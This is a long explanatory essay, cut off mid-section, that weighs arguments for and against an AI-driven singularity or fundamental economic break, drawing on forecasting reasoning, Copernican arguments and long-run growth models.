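# Will AI transform the human condition? The sceptics' arguments against a singularity or a fundamental break

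## What would count as a singularity or a fundamental break?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives technological change so fast that human affairs break with all precedent. Most people who expect one think it would come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. A fundamental break is a broader idea, meaning a change in how people live as large as the coming of farming or industry, whatever the cause. Somebody can expect AI to bring a fundamental break and still doubt the singularity, though the two are often confused.

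### Where the idea came from

The term "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the computing pioneer by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster and faster. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people know them. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a well-defined value. For example, the curve 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1, and its value grows without limit as t approaches 1 from below.

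The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

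Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the singularity in a 1983 opinion article and made the term famous ten years later at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for routes other than AI, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. His best analogy was with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such experiments faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals.

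Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also said that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving at some point in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the runaway would never start.

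The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. His argument rested on exponential trends, especially Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He argued that people expect the recent pace of change to continue, when the pace itself is rising. The twenty-first century would therefore bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than 100, a line that appears in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book in 2005 and reprinted his review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). In his summary, Kurzweil expected computers to surpass the human mind, and genetics, nanotechnology and robotics then to transform medicine and the body, until people could upload themselves into computers and live for ever. Quiggin replied that outside computing the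 pace of change had slowed to a crawl. He noted that his copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished several senses in which people used the word "singularity". They ranged from a loose sense, ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, to a very strict one, a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers took the core sense to be an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He then restated Good's argument in steps, using three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent person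 by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long. Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers allows a much slower timetable than Kurzweil, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years.

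Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but not better. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that machines take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so in theory speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers granted that physical limits make this impossible, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

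The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many advocates argue only for exponential growth, such as 2 to the power t, which climbs quickly but stays finite at every date. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculated that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would need twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where the growth rate itself keeps climbing, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Thorstad therefore defined a singularity as requiring that the general intelligence of self-improving machines grow at an accelerating rate until history reaches a radical discontinuity.

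### A yardstick in the growth figures

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so claims of runaway intelligence are hard to test. Walsh noted that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so such a claim means little until someone specifies the scale.

The economist Robin Hanson defines a singularity by economic growth alone, as a jump in the world economy's growth rate on the scale of those that came with farming and industry. A related term, explosive growth, means growth at roughly ten times today's rate of about 3 percent a year, or about 30 percent, though many economists use a lower threshold of 15 percent. After a decade at 3 percent, output is a third larger. After a decade at 15 percent it is four times as large, and at 30 percent nearly fourteen times. A statistician could tell these growth rates apart within a few years without a theory of mind.

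The measure has gaps, since a cheap cure for a common disease would change many lives but add little to measured output. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer offered a cruder test that covers such cases: if AI changes human life for ever, nobody will have to persuade anyone that it has happened. This seems to describe a fundamental break correctly, but it doesn't help forecasters, because people can apply it only afterwards.

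### Three claims that travel together

The expectation now common among people who work on AI and its safety is more specific than anything in Good or Vinge. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls it the "superintelligence perspective" and breaks it into three claims:

- Imminent recursive self-improvement: within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will dramatically speed up progress.
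- Imminent superintelligence: that process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task.
- Imminent transformation: superintelligence will remake the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade, where electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, believes something close to all of this. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (November 2026), he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", and that coming models could automate AI research, improve themselves past human ability and greatly speed up work in fields such as biology.

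The claims support one another, but a person can accept recursive self-improvement and still deny transformation. Suppose that by 2028 AI does nearly all the work of building AI, and models improve at several times the present rate. All of that can happen inside a few companies and their data centres. Whether hospitals, courts and building sites change as quickly depends on regulators, managers, customers and a great deal of physical work, none of which speeds up merely because the models improve faster. A person can also accept recursive self-improvement but doubt superintelligence, because each round of improvement might yield less than the one before.

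Any argument about these claims has to start from what AI can already do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof. An OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that measures such abilities, tracks the length of task that models complete half the time. Williams reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. METR also judged that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since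 October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. More than a billion people use AI. Denials of what AI can do now are out of date. In February 2026 deBoer described language models as an elaborate autocomplete that does no thinking. Whether or not they think, we can no longer use that description to predict what they will fail to do.

### What the sceptics deny

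Sceptics part company with the superintelligence perspective at different points, and an argument that works at one of them can leave the rest untouched.

Some deny that AI can become so able. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more generally that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), replied that a word can be vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. It may be unclear whether a taller person or a fatter one is bigger, but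 a cruise ship is bigger than both, and he thinks GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-2 in the same plain sense. He also noted that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, which GPT-4 then did. Alexander's reply refutes the idea that "more intelligent" has no meaning when applied to machines, but it does less to answer Pinker's point about experiment, which bears on how quickly even a very intelligent system could learn new things about the world.

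Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that they will then rapidly surpass it, mainly because he expects improvements to become harder to find. Walsh similarly predicted in 2016 that AI would become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but without a runaway increase in intelligence.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly. In *Human Life in a Post AGI World*, a talk about life after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), he rated AI's present abilities highly and expected a good deal of change in Hollywood film-making, for example. But he said that some people he knows at Anthropic expect everything to be rebuilt within a year or two, and he called this very wrong, saying "the human bottlenecks are slow". The best-known name for this outlook is "AI as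 normal technology", which comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

deBoer's deepest objection concerns the human condition itself. In deBoer's *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* (2024) he allowed that AI would improve the quality of life, and he expected gene editing to transform much of human life within a century. He denied that any technology would abolish death or the laws of physics, and he thought that people adapt to marvels and drift back towards their usual level of contentment. This could be true even if all three of the claims that Williams lists were true as well. An economy that grew by 30 percent a year might still consist of people who grow bored with their gadgets and die sooner than they would like. As an objection to forecasts of explosive growth, then, it has no force; it tells against Kurzweil's promise of immortality.

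Williams calls himself a responsible AI sceptic. Such a sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and does not predict that it is about to hit a wall or suppose that human abilities rest on some mystery that no machine could reproduce. The doubt concerns the speed and scale of change. Williams knows of no knockdown argument for scepticism, so he thinks the sceptic has to allow that the other side may be right. He also accepts that even the strongest sceptical arguments give no reason to doubt the direction of change. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* (2026), an interview with Yascha Mounk, he said he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time. He therefore expects a fundamental break but doubts that there will be a singularity.

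### How forecasters talk about odds

Much of the argument over AI is about probabilities, and a kitchen renovation can illustrate the terms forecasters use for them. A builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, allowing one week to strip the room, two for pipes and wiring, and three for cabinets and tiles. He is taking the inside view, forecasting from the details of the particular case. The owner instead asks ten neighbours about their kitchens, and eight say the work ran late. She is taking the outside view, forecasting from similar past cases. The ten kitchens are her reference class. Eight in ten is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within that class. It gives her a prior of 80 percent, the probability she assigns to a late finish before considering the details of her own job.

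Then she sees that all her materials are already in the garage. Two of the eight late jobs had started that way, and so had both of the jobs that finished on time. Since half of those four kitchens ran late, she lowers her estimate to 50 percent.

Williams begins his own case for scepticism with the prior that crazy things rarely happen, and the largest and fastest transformation in human history, due within a few years, would be very crazy. Those who expect it rely mostly on the inside view, reasoning from how models improve and what follows once models do the improving. A sceptic who prefers the outside view still has to choose a reference class, and that choice can nearly determine the answer. The base rate of a singularity is zero among technologies such as electricity and the internet, but developments that changed the growth rate of the whole economy, as farming and industry did, usually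 brought a break.

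## Is it unlikely that we live at a turning point in history?

The widest outside view takes all of human history as its reference class. Few centuries have turned history in a new direction, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about the present one should expect it to be ordinary. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer made this argument against Yuval Noah Harari, a popular historian who expects AI to bring the most consequential revolution ever. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that people do not observe the universe from a privileged place. deBoer wants commentators, especially those who write about AI, to assume the same about their place in time.

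Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer allows them another 50,000, which makes 300,000 in all. He put a long life of 100 years at 0.33 percent of that total, but it is 0.033 percent, or one part in 3,000, which makes his argument ten times stronger. He adds that people experience everything through their own minds, which inclines them to overrate themselves and their era. He grants that some people do live at special times, but he thinks anyone who claims to be one of them needs extraordinary evidence.

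### Years, people and progress

deBoer named Scott Alexander among the writers who routinely break the rule, and Alexander answered on his blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) opens by trying deBoer's method on the past. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack. That happened within deBoer's own lifetime, which by his method is a coincidence of about one in 3,000. But nobody could have started a nuclear war in 184,500 BC. The risk was never spread evenly over the years, and the method assumes that it was.

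Alexander adapted an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that the right way to measure a lifetime's share of history depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes don't depend on what people are doing, so for them the measure is years, and deBoer's tiny fraction is correct. Great playwrights appear roughly in proportion to the number of people, and about 7 percent of everyone ever born is alive today, a figure deBoer had cited to show how few we are. Inventions and the dangers that come with them follow technological and economic progress.

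Progress is harder to measure. During deBoer's life, world output rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion, so two-thirds of all growth in output, counted in dollars, happened in that time. But dollars exaggerate the importance of recent changes. A new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more grain than the invention of farming did when it raised one from 10 to 100, yet nobody would call the tractor more important. Logarithms correct for this by counting ratios, so a rise from 1 to 3 counts as much as a rise from 40 to 120. By this measure, Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that about 20 percent of all growth in output happened within deBoer's life. For total factor productivity, a rough measure of technology and efficiency, he estimated about 15 percent by eye from a published paper, and he used that figure.

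He then took Hanson's definition of a singularity as a jump in growth, of which there have been two, with farming and with industry. If a lifetime contains 15 percent of all progress, and the whole record contains two jumps, then a lifetime should contain 0.3 of them, which Alexander treated as a probability of about 30 percent. Strictly, 0.3 is the expected number of jumps, and a few lifetimes would contain more than one. If jumps arrive at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent. The same sum for each of the measures gives:

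| What the jumps follow | Share within one life | Expected jumps per life | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.033% | 0.0007 | 0.07% |
| People | 7% | 0.14 | 13% |
| Progress | 15% | 0.30 | 26% |

The answers differ by a factor of almost 400, and nothing has changed except the measure.

### How firm is the 26 percent?

Progress is surely a better measure than years for a change that people bring about by inventing things. The 20 percent figure is still less reliable than it looks, because it depends on where the record begins. Output tripled during deBoer's life, so if that was 20 percent of all logarithmic growth, the whole record contains five triplings. Going back five triplings from $120 trillion gives about $0.5 trillion a year. Five million hunter-gatherers would each have had to earn $100,000 a year to produce that. The record must therefore start long after the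 first farmers, so it contains one jump rather than two.

A record that includes farming might start with those five million people producing $1,000 each. It would then contain about nine triplings, deBoer's life would make up 11 percent of it, and the chance of a jump in one lifetime would fall to 20 percent. The productivity figure probably has the same flaw, since nobody has measured productivity back to the start of farming.

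Two events are also a very small sample. If jumps arrive at random, an average of anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 jumps over the whole record could plausibly have produced two, which puts the chance of a jump in one lifetime between 4 and 66 percent. The estimate also depends on how forecasters count jumps. Someone who treats electricity and the engine as a separate jump from the first factories has three events and gets 36 percent.

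deBoer had a different complaint. In his rejoinder deBoer pointed out that Alexander's method would have given people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much cause to think their times extraordinary, and yet Alexander seems to think that the present matters more. This is right about the method, which gives no reason to single out the 2020s. His examples work against him, however. The 1810s fell in the middle of the Industrial Revolution. As for the 1910s, deBoer argues in the same essay that an American who travelled from 1910 to 1960 would find the world utterly transformed. By his figures about 15 percent of infants died in their first year in the 1910s, and 2.6 percent in 1960, by which time almost every home had plumbing and electricity. An American of 1910 who expected to live through extraordinary times would have been correct.

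The same American would have been wrong to expect a jump on Hanson's scale. But if the chance of a jump is 26 percent per lifetime, as forecast, three lifetimes in a row would pass without one about 41 percent of the time.

deBoer also objects to growth as a measure because progress has slowed since about 1970. The slowdown is already in Alexander's 15 percent, since slower growth makes a recent lifetime's share smaller. It would lower the odds further only if it continued.

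### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published a more careful Copernican argument in *Nature* in 1993, and *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) described how its predictions had fared. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95 percent chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95 percent of its span, after the first fortieth and before the last. If only one fortieth has passed, its future is 39 times as long as its past. If only one fortieth remains, its future is 1/39 as long as its past. So with 95 percent confidence, it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. Homo sapiens, at 200,000 years old, should have between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years left.

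Gott tested the formula on things that would end soon enough for him to check its predictions. On the day the article came out, 44 plays and musicals were open on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 313 national leaders then in power, the formula was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case still undecided. This is very close to the expected success rate of 95 percent.

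Gott's formula fails when the moment of observation isn't random. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. The physicist Carlton Caves proposed a test on dogs, and collected the ages of 24 that belonged to members of his department. The formula gives a four-week-old puppy only a 2.5 percent chance of living three more years, which is far too low. Gott replied that the formula holds for a dog picked at random, and that the youngest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepted that the method has some truth but denied that it has universal predictive power. His doubts matter here because to use the formula properly, you must already know that your moment is not special, and with AI that is the point in dispute.

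Extra information also improves the formula's predictions. When Gott published, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the formula predicted he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Gott showed that the record of earlier presidents, together with the two-term limit, narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days later.

Even if Gott's formula is sound, it undercuts deBoer's conclusion. Rapid economic growth has lasted about 250 years. By Gott's reasoning, the chance that something 250 years old lasts at least another t years is 250/(250 + t). The chance that the present era of growth lasts another fifty years is therefore 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance that it ends within that time, whether in an explosion or in stagnation. That is about 500 times deBoer's 0.033 percent, and it comes from the same Copernican assumption, applied to the age of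 an era instead of the age of the species.

### The hinge of history

Philosophers have argued about a stronger claim than Hanson's. Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", because we are gaining the power to destroy ourselves and have not yet learned to use it safely. William MacAskill disagreed in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), where he measured how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending resources then rather than investing them for later. On this measure, the hinge claim means that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number.

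MacAskill assumed that you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. If people settle even a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. Your chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence that multiplied the odds by about ten million, whereas a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance multiplies the odds of its hypothesis by about three. MacAskill thought that the case for an AI-driven turning point consisted of informal arguments.

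MacAskill also thought the claim "fishy", and he explained why with a pack of cards. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, but people don't usually doubt that the pack was shuffled. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, though, people suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that explains the sequence much better than chance does. In the same way, if you conclude that you live at the most important time ever, it is more likely that you made a mistake in your reasoning than that you are right. His example of someone who drew this conclusion is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states: "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

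MacAskill also argued from past trends. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew of no way to protect humanity's long-term future, and held moral views that we now deplore. People's power to do good has grown with their knowledge since then, so we should expect later generations to have more of that power than we do.

*The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), identifies a flaw in the first argument. People who believe in the hinge usually do so because they fear that humanity may soon die out, so a fair prior has to include short futures as well as long ones. The correct prior is the average of the odds over all possible futures, which can be far higher than the odds in a future of average size. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last. If they are,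 each has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. Multiplying by 10 percent gives 1 in 77,000, so this possibility alone lifts the prior thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Mogensen also noticed that MacAskill's argument from past trends requires us to be more influential than everyone before us, which is the sort of claim that MacAskill's first argument treats as improbable.

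Ord objected to spreading the prior evenly across centuries. Extinction can happen only once, and so can an event that fixes civilisation's values for good, so if either happens early, it cannot happen again later. The prior should therefore be higher for early centuries than for late ones. Ord illustrated this with a standard rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet. After 2,000 centuries without a decisive event, the rule gives about 1 in 4,000 for the next century. Ord preferred to measure history by lives. He estimated that people alive today are about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of history, and the rule gives about 1 in 40. MacAskill replied that the answer depends heavily on the chosen reference class, and that the rule would have made it very likely that the most influential people lived long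 ago.

Both replies are fair, but Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill was estimating the chance of being among the people best placed to influence one. To forecast what AI will do, we need the chance of the event. MacAskill's tiny probabilities are even less relevant to the kind of fundamental break Hanson has in mind, such as the Industrial Revolution, which did not settle the fate of everyone who came after. They do count against Bostrom's stronger view that the first superintelligence might decide the whole future.

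MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that he had been informally comparing outside-view and inside-view forecasts since 2017. The inside view had done better on the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He also argued that this decade might be unlike a randomly chosen one because spending on AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. His comparison deserves some caution, because he chose the cases himself, wished he had kept a formal score, and acknowledged that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, did not share his views. Still, a track record is the right kind of evidence for answering the charge of fishiness, since that charge is about whether the reasoning is reliable.

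Holden Karnofsky used to find such claims too grand to believe, but his *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* argues that no view of our situation can be ordinary. He thinks AI could lead this century to technology for settling the galaxy. A more cautious person might expect this to take 100,000 years, but the galaxy's timeline runs to billions of years, so both views put us at the very start of its settlement. A sceptic can reply that settlement will never happen. Karnofsky puts the chance of that above 50 percent, but he thinks it would take wild confidence to rule settlement out. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that whatever stopped other species will stop us too.

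This argument works well against people who reject a forecast only because it would make our time unusual, but it gives little support to a forecast of great change in the next few decades. If the change is certain to come at some point in the next 100,000 years, and every century is equally likely, the chance that it comes in this one is 0.1 percent.

### How far should evidence move the odds?

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior very quickly. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of a baby whose chance of being born in Los Angeles is 1 in 2,000, until it looks out of the window and sees the Hollywood sign. Suppose that a tenth of the city's maternity wards have such a view, and that one ward in a million elsewhere has a view that looks the same. The sight is then 100,000 times likelier in Los Angeles. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 2,000 by 100,000 gives 50 to 1, or a 98 percent chance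 that the baby was born there.

The evidence about AI is weaker than the Hollywood sign. A machine-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far more likely if AI will soon surpass people at research than if it has stalled. But it is nearly as likely if very able AI spreads slowly and growth stays near 3 percent, which Cowen and Williams think more probable. Such a proof therefore raises the odds that AI will become very able much more than it raises the odds of a break. Suppose all the evidence so far is ten times as likely if a break is coming as if it isn't. Alexander's 26 percent then rises to 78 percent, and the prior by years rises from 0.07 percent to 0.7 percent. Raising the prior by years to an even chance would take evidence of about 1,500 to 1.

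The choice of measure therefore still matters a great deal, and the case for measuring by progress is good enough that deBoer's principle can't justify dismissing a break within a lifetime. The principle is more useful against forecasts of an imminent break. Alexander's figure of 0.3 jumps covers the roughly forty years that deBoer had lived when they argued. At that rate, the chance of a jump beginning is about 7 percent in any given decade and about 2 percent in any three years. Evidence that favours a jump within three years by ten to one would raise the latter figure to about 19 percent. The evidence would have to favour it by more than forty to one to make it more likely than not.

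## Does the long record of economic growth point to a break?

Both sides of this argument use the same figures for world output but start their charts at different dates. A chart that begins in 1950 shows steady growth of a few percent a year that looks likely to continue. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* includes a chart that begins in 5000 BC, in which output grows very slowly for thousands of years and then rises almost vertically. People who expect explosive growth from AI think this acceleration is the real pattern and the steady growth since 1950 is a pause in it. Sceptics think growth had its best years in the twentieth century.

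### Growth in steps

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted the record since two million BC with three periods of steady growth. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures come from population estimates. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and about every 909 years once farming dominated. Hanson estimated industry's doubling time at 6.3 years, but the whole economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he attributed to a slow transition to industry that was only half complete.

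Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. If another mode brought a similar jump, Hanson calculated, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, output would grow six-million-fold in a year. He admitted that this seems fantastic, but he thought a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

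The model is much worse at predicting dates. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Growth has also not followed the model since Hanson published it. If the world were halfway towards doubling its output every 6.3 years, growth should have sped up, but output took 19 years to double after 2000. The size of the expected jump is also uncertain, because it is estimated from only two earlier jumps.

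### A curve that reaches infinity

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the steps with a single curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Using output figures back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, the first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13, the third 9, and the fourth 6. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, the times shrink by a fixed proportion, so their sum is finite, and output becomes infinite after about 61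 years.

The economic reason for such a curve is a feedback loop. A larger economy can feed more people, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a new idea at once without using it up.

Roodman added random shocks to the curve to get probabilities. In the resulting model, the median year for output to explode is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman didn't take infinite output literally, since it would break the laws of physics. He read it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could shoot up or collapse. He also pointed out that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady; their standard models just assume it.

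But the curve implies much faster growth than the economy actually had. Leaving the shocks aside, an economy with B at 0.55 can get from 2019 to infinity by 2047 only if it is already growing by about 6.5 percent a year, and the real rate was about 3 percent. An older curve of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population is now growing by only about 1 percent a year. Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer meant more people.

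Roodman's curve depends on the same loop. Those who still expect an explosion think AI could restore it, because an economy that can manufacture researchers can turn output into new ideas again. They may be right, but the growth record can't show what AI will be able to do.

Hanson's three growth modes also fit the past better than a smooth curve does. The best smooth curve he could find reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10 percent on average, compared with 1.7 percent for the three modes, although the modes have more adjustable parameters. Since the growth rate can stay the same for centuries within a mode, recent steady growth is less of a problem for Hanson than for Roodman.

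### Exponentials and S-curves

As *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* recounts, the physicist Theodore Modis objected to Kurzweil's exponential charts, arguing that growth which looks exponential often turns out to follow an S-curve, which climbs ever more steeply, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. His examples included population and oil production. Gordon Moore said in 2005 that Moore's law could not hold for ever.

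Early in an S-curve, we can't tell from the data whether growth is exponential or will level off. For example, a quantity might start at 1 and at first double every period. If it has a ceiling, its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached.

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
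| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

In period 5 the three differ by at most 3 percent, which measurement errors could easily hide. By period 15 one has almost stopped growing, and the other two are more than thirty times larger.

This is a good answer to anyone who offers a chart as proof that a trend will continue. But it can't show that the trend is about to stop, because in period 5 nobody can tell a ceiling of 1,000 from a ceiling of a million either. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, and that a new one takes over when it levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Whether a successor will arrive in time depends on the engineering, and can't be judged from the shape of the curve so far.

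### Has the peak already passed?

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the United States had its great century between 1870 and 1970. Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed nearly every part of daily life, and most of those changes could happen only once. deBoer, who relies on Gordon, compares his traveller from 1910 to 1960 with one who goes from 1960 to 2010.

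| United States | 1910s | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 150 | 26 | 6 |
| Men's life expectancy | 45–50 | over 65 | 76 |
| Homes with a telephone | 10% | 90% | nearly all |

The second traveller would find better versions of things he already had. deBoer also objects to charts that make recent progress look steeper than it was. Sputnik and Apollo 17 were fifteen years apart, as were the first iPhone and the iPhone 14.

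Part of this contrast comes from the choice of measure. Infant deaths fell by 124 per thousand over the first half-century and by only 20 over the second, but the rate fell nearly sixfold and then more than fourfold. The share of homes with a telephone can't exceed 100 percent, and it doesn't rise when the telephone becomes a camera, a map and a library.

Measures without a ceiling have slowed too, and the economist Thomas Philippon has an explanation that doesn't require invention to have declined. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity grows by a percentage of its current level. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that it instead rises by roughly the same amount each year. A productivity index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2 percent at first, but by only 1 percent fifty years later, when it stands at 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido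 and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts also fit it.

Additive growth is evidence against extending an exponential into the future, and stronger evidence against Roodman's curve. But Philippon also found that the yearly gain grew larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his record has rare jumps too, though much smaller ones than Hanson's. A slowdown since 1970 is weak evidence against another jump, because the farming economy grew at much the same slow rate for thousands of years before industry.

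### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs that a jump in growth had begun. He noted that the cost of computing had fallen by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012, while overall growth had not sped up. One reason is that information can't replace goods such as food, and producing most things still takes labour, energy and materials.

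Nordhaus argues that the effect of computing on growth depends on how easily information can replace everything else, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs hold the economy back, and further gains in computing eventually make no difference. If it is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with computers, computers help to produce more computers, and growth accelerates without limit. When Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10 percent a year, growth exploded after about 70 years.

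He then tested American data for seven things that should happen on the way there.

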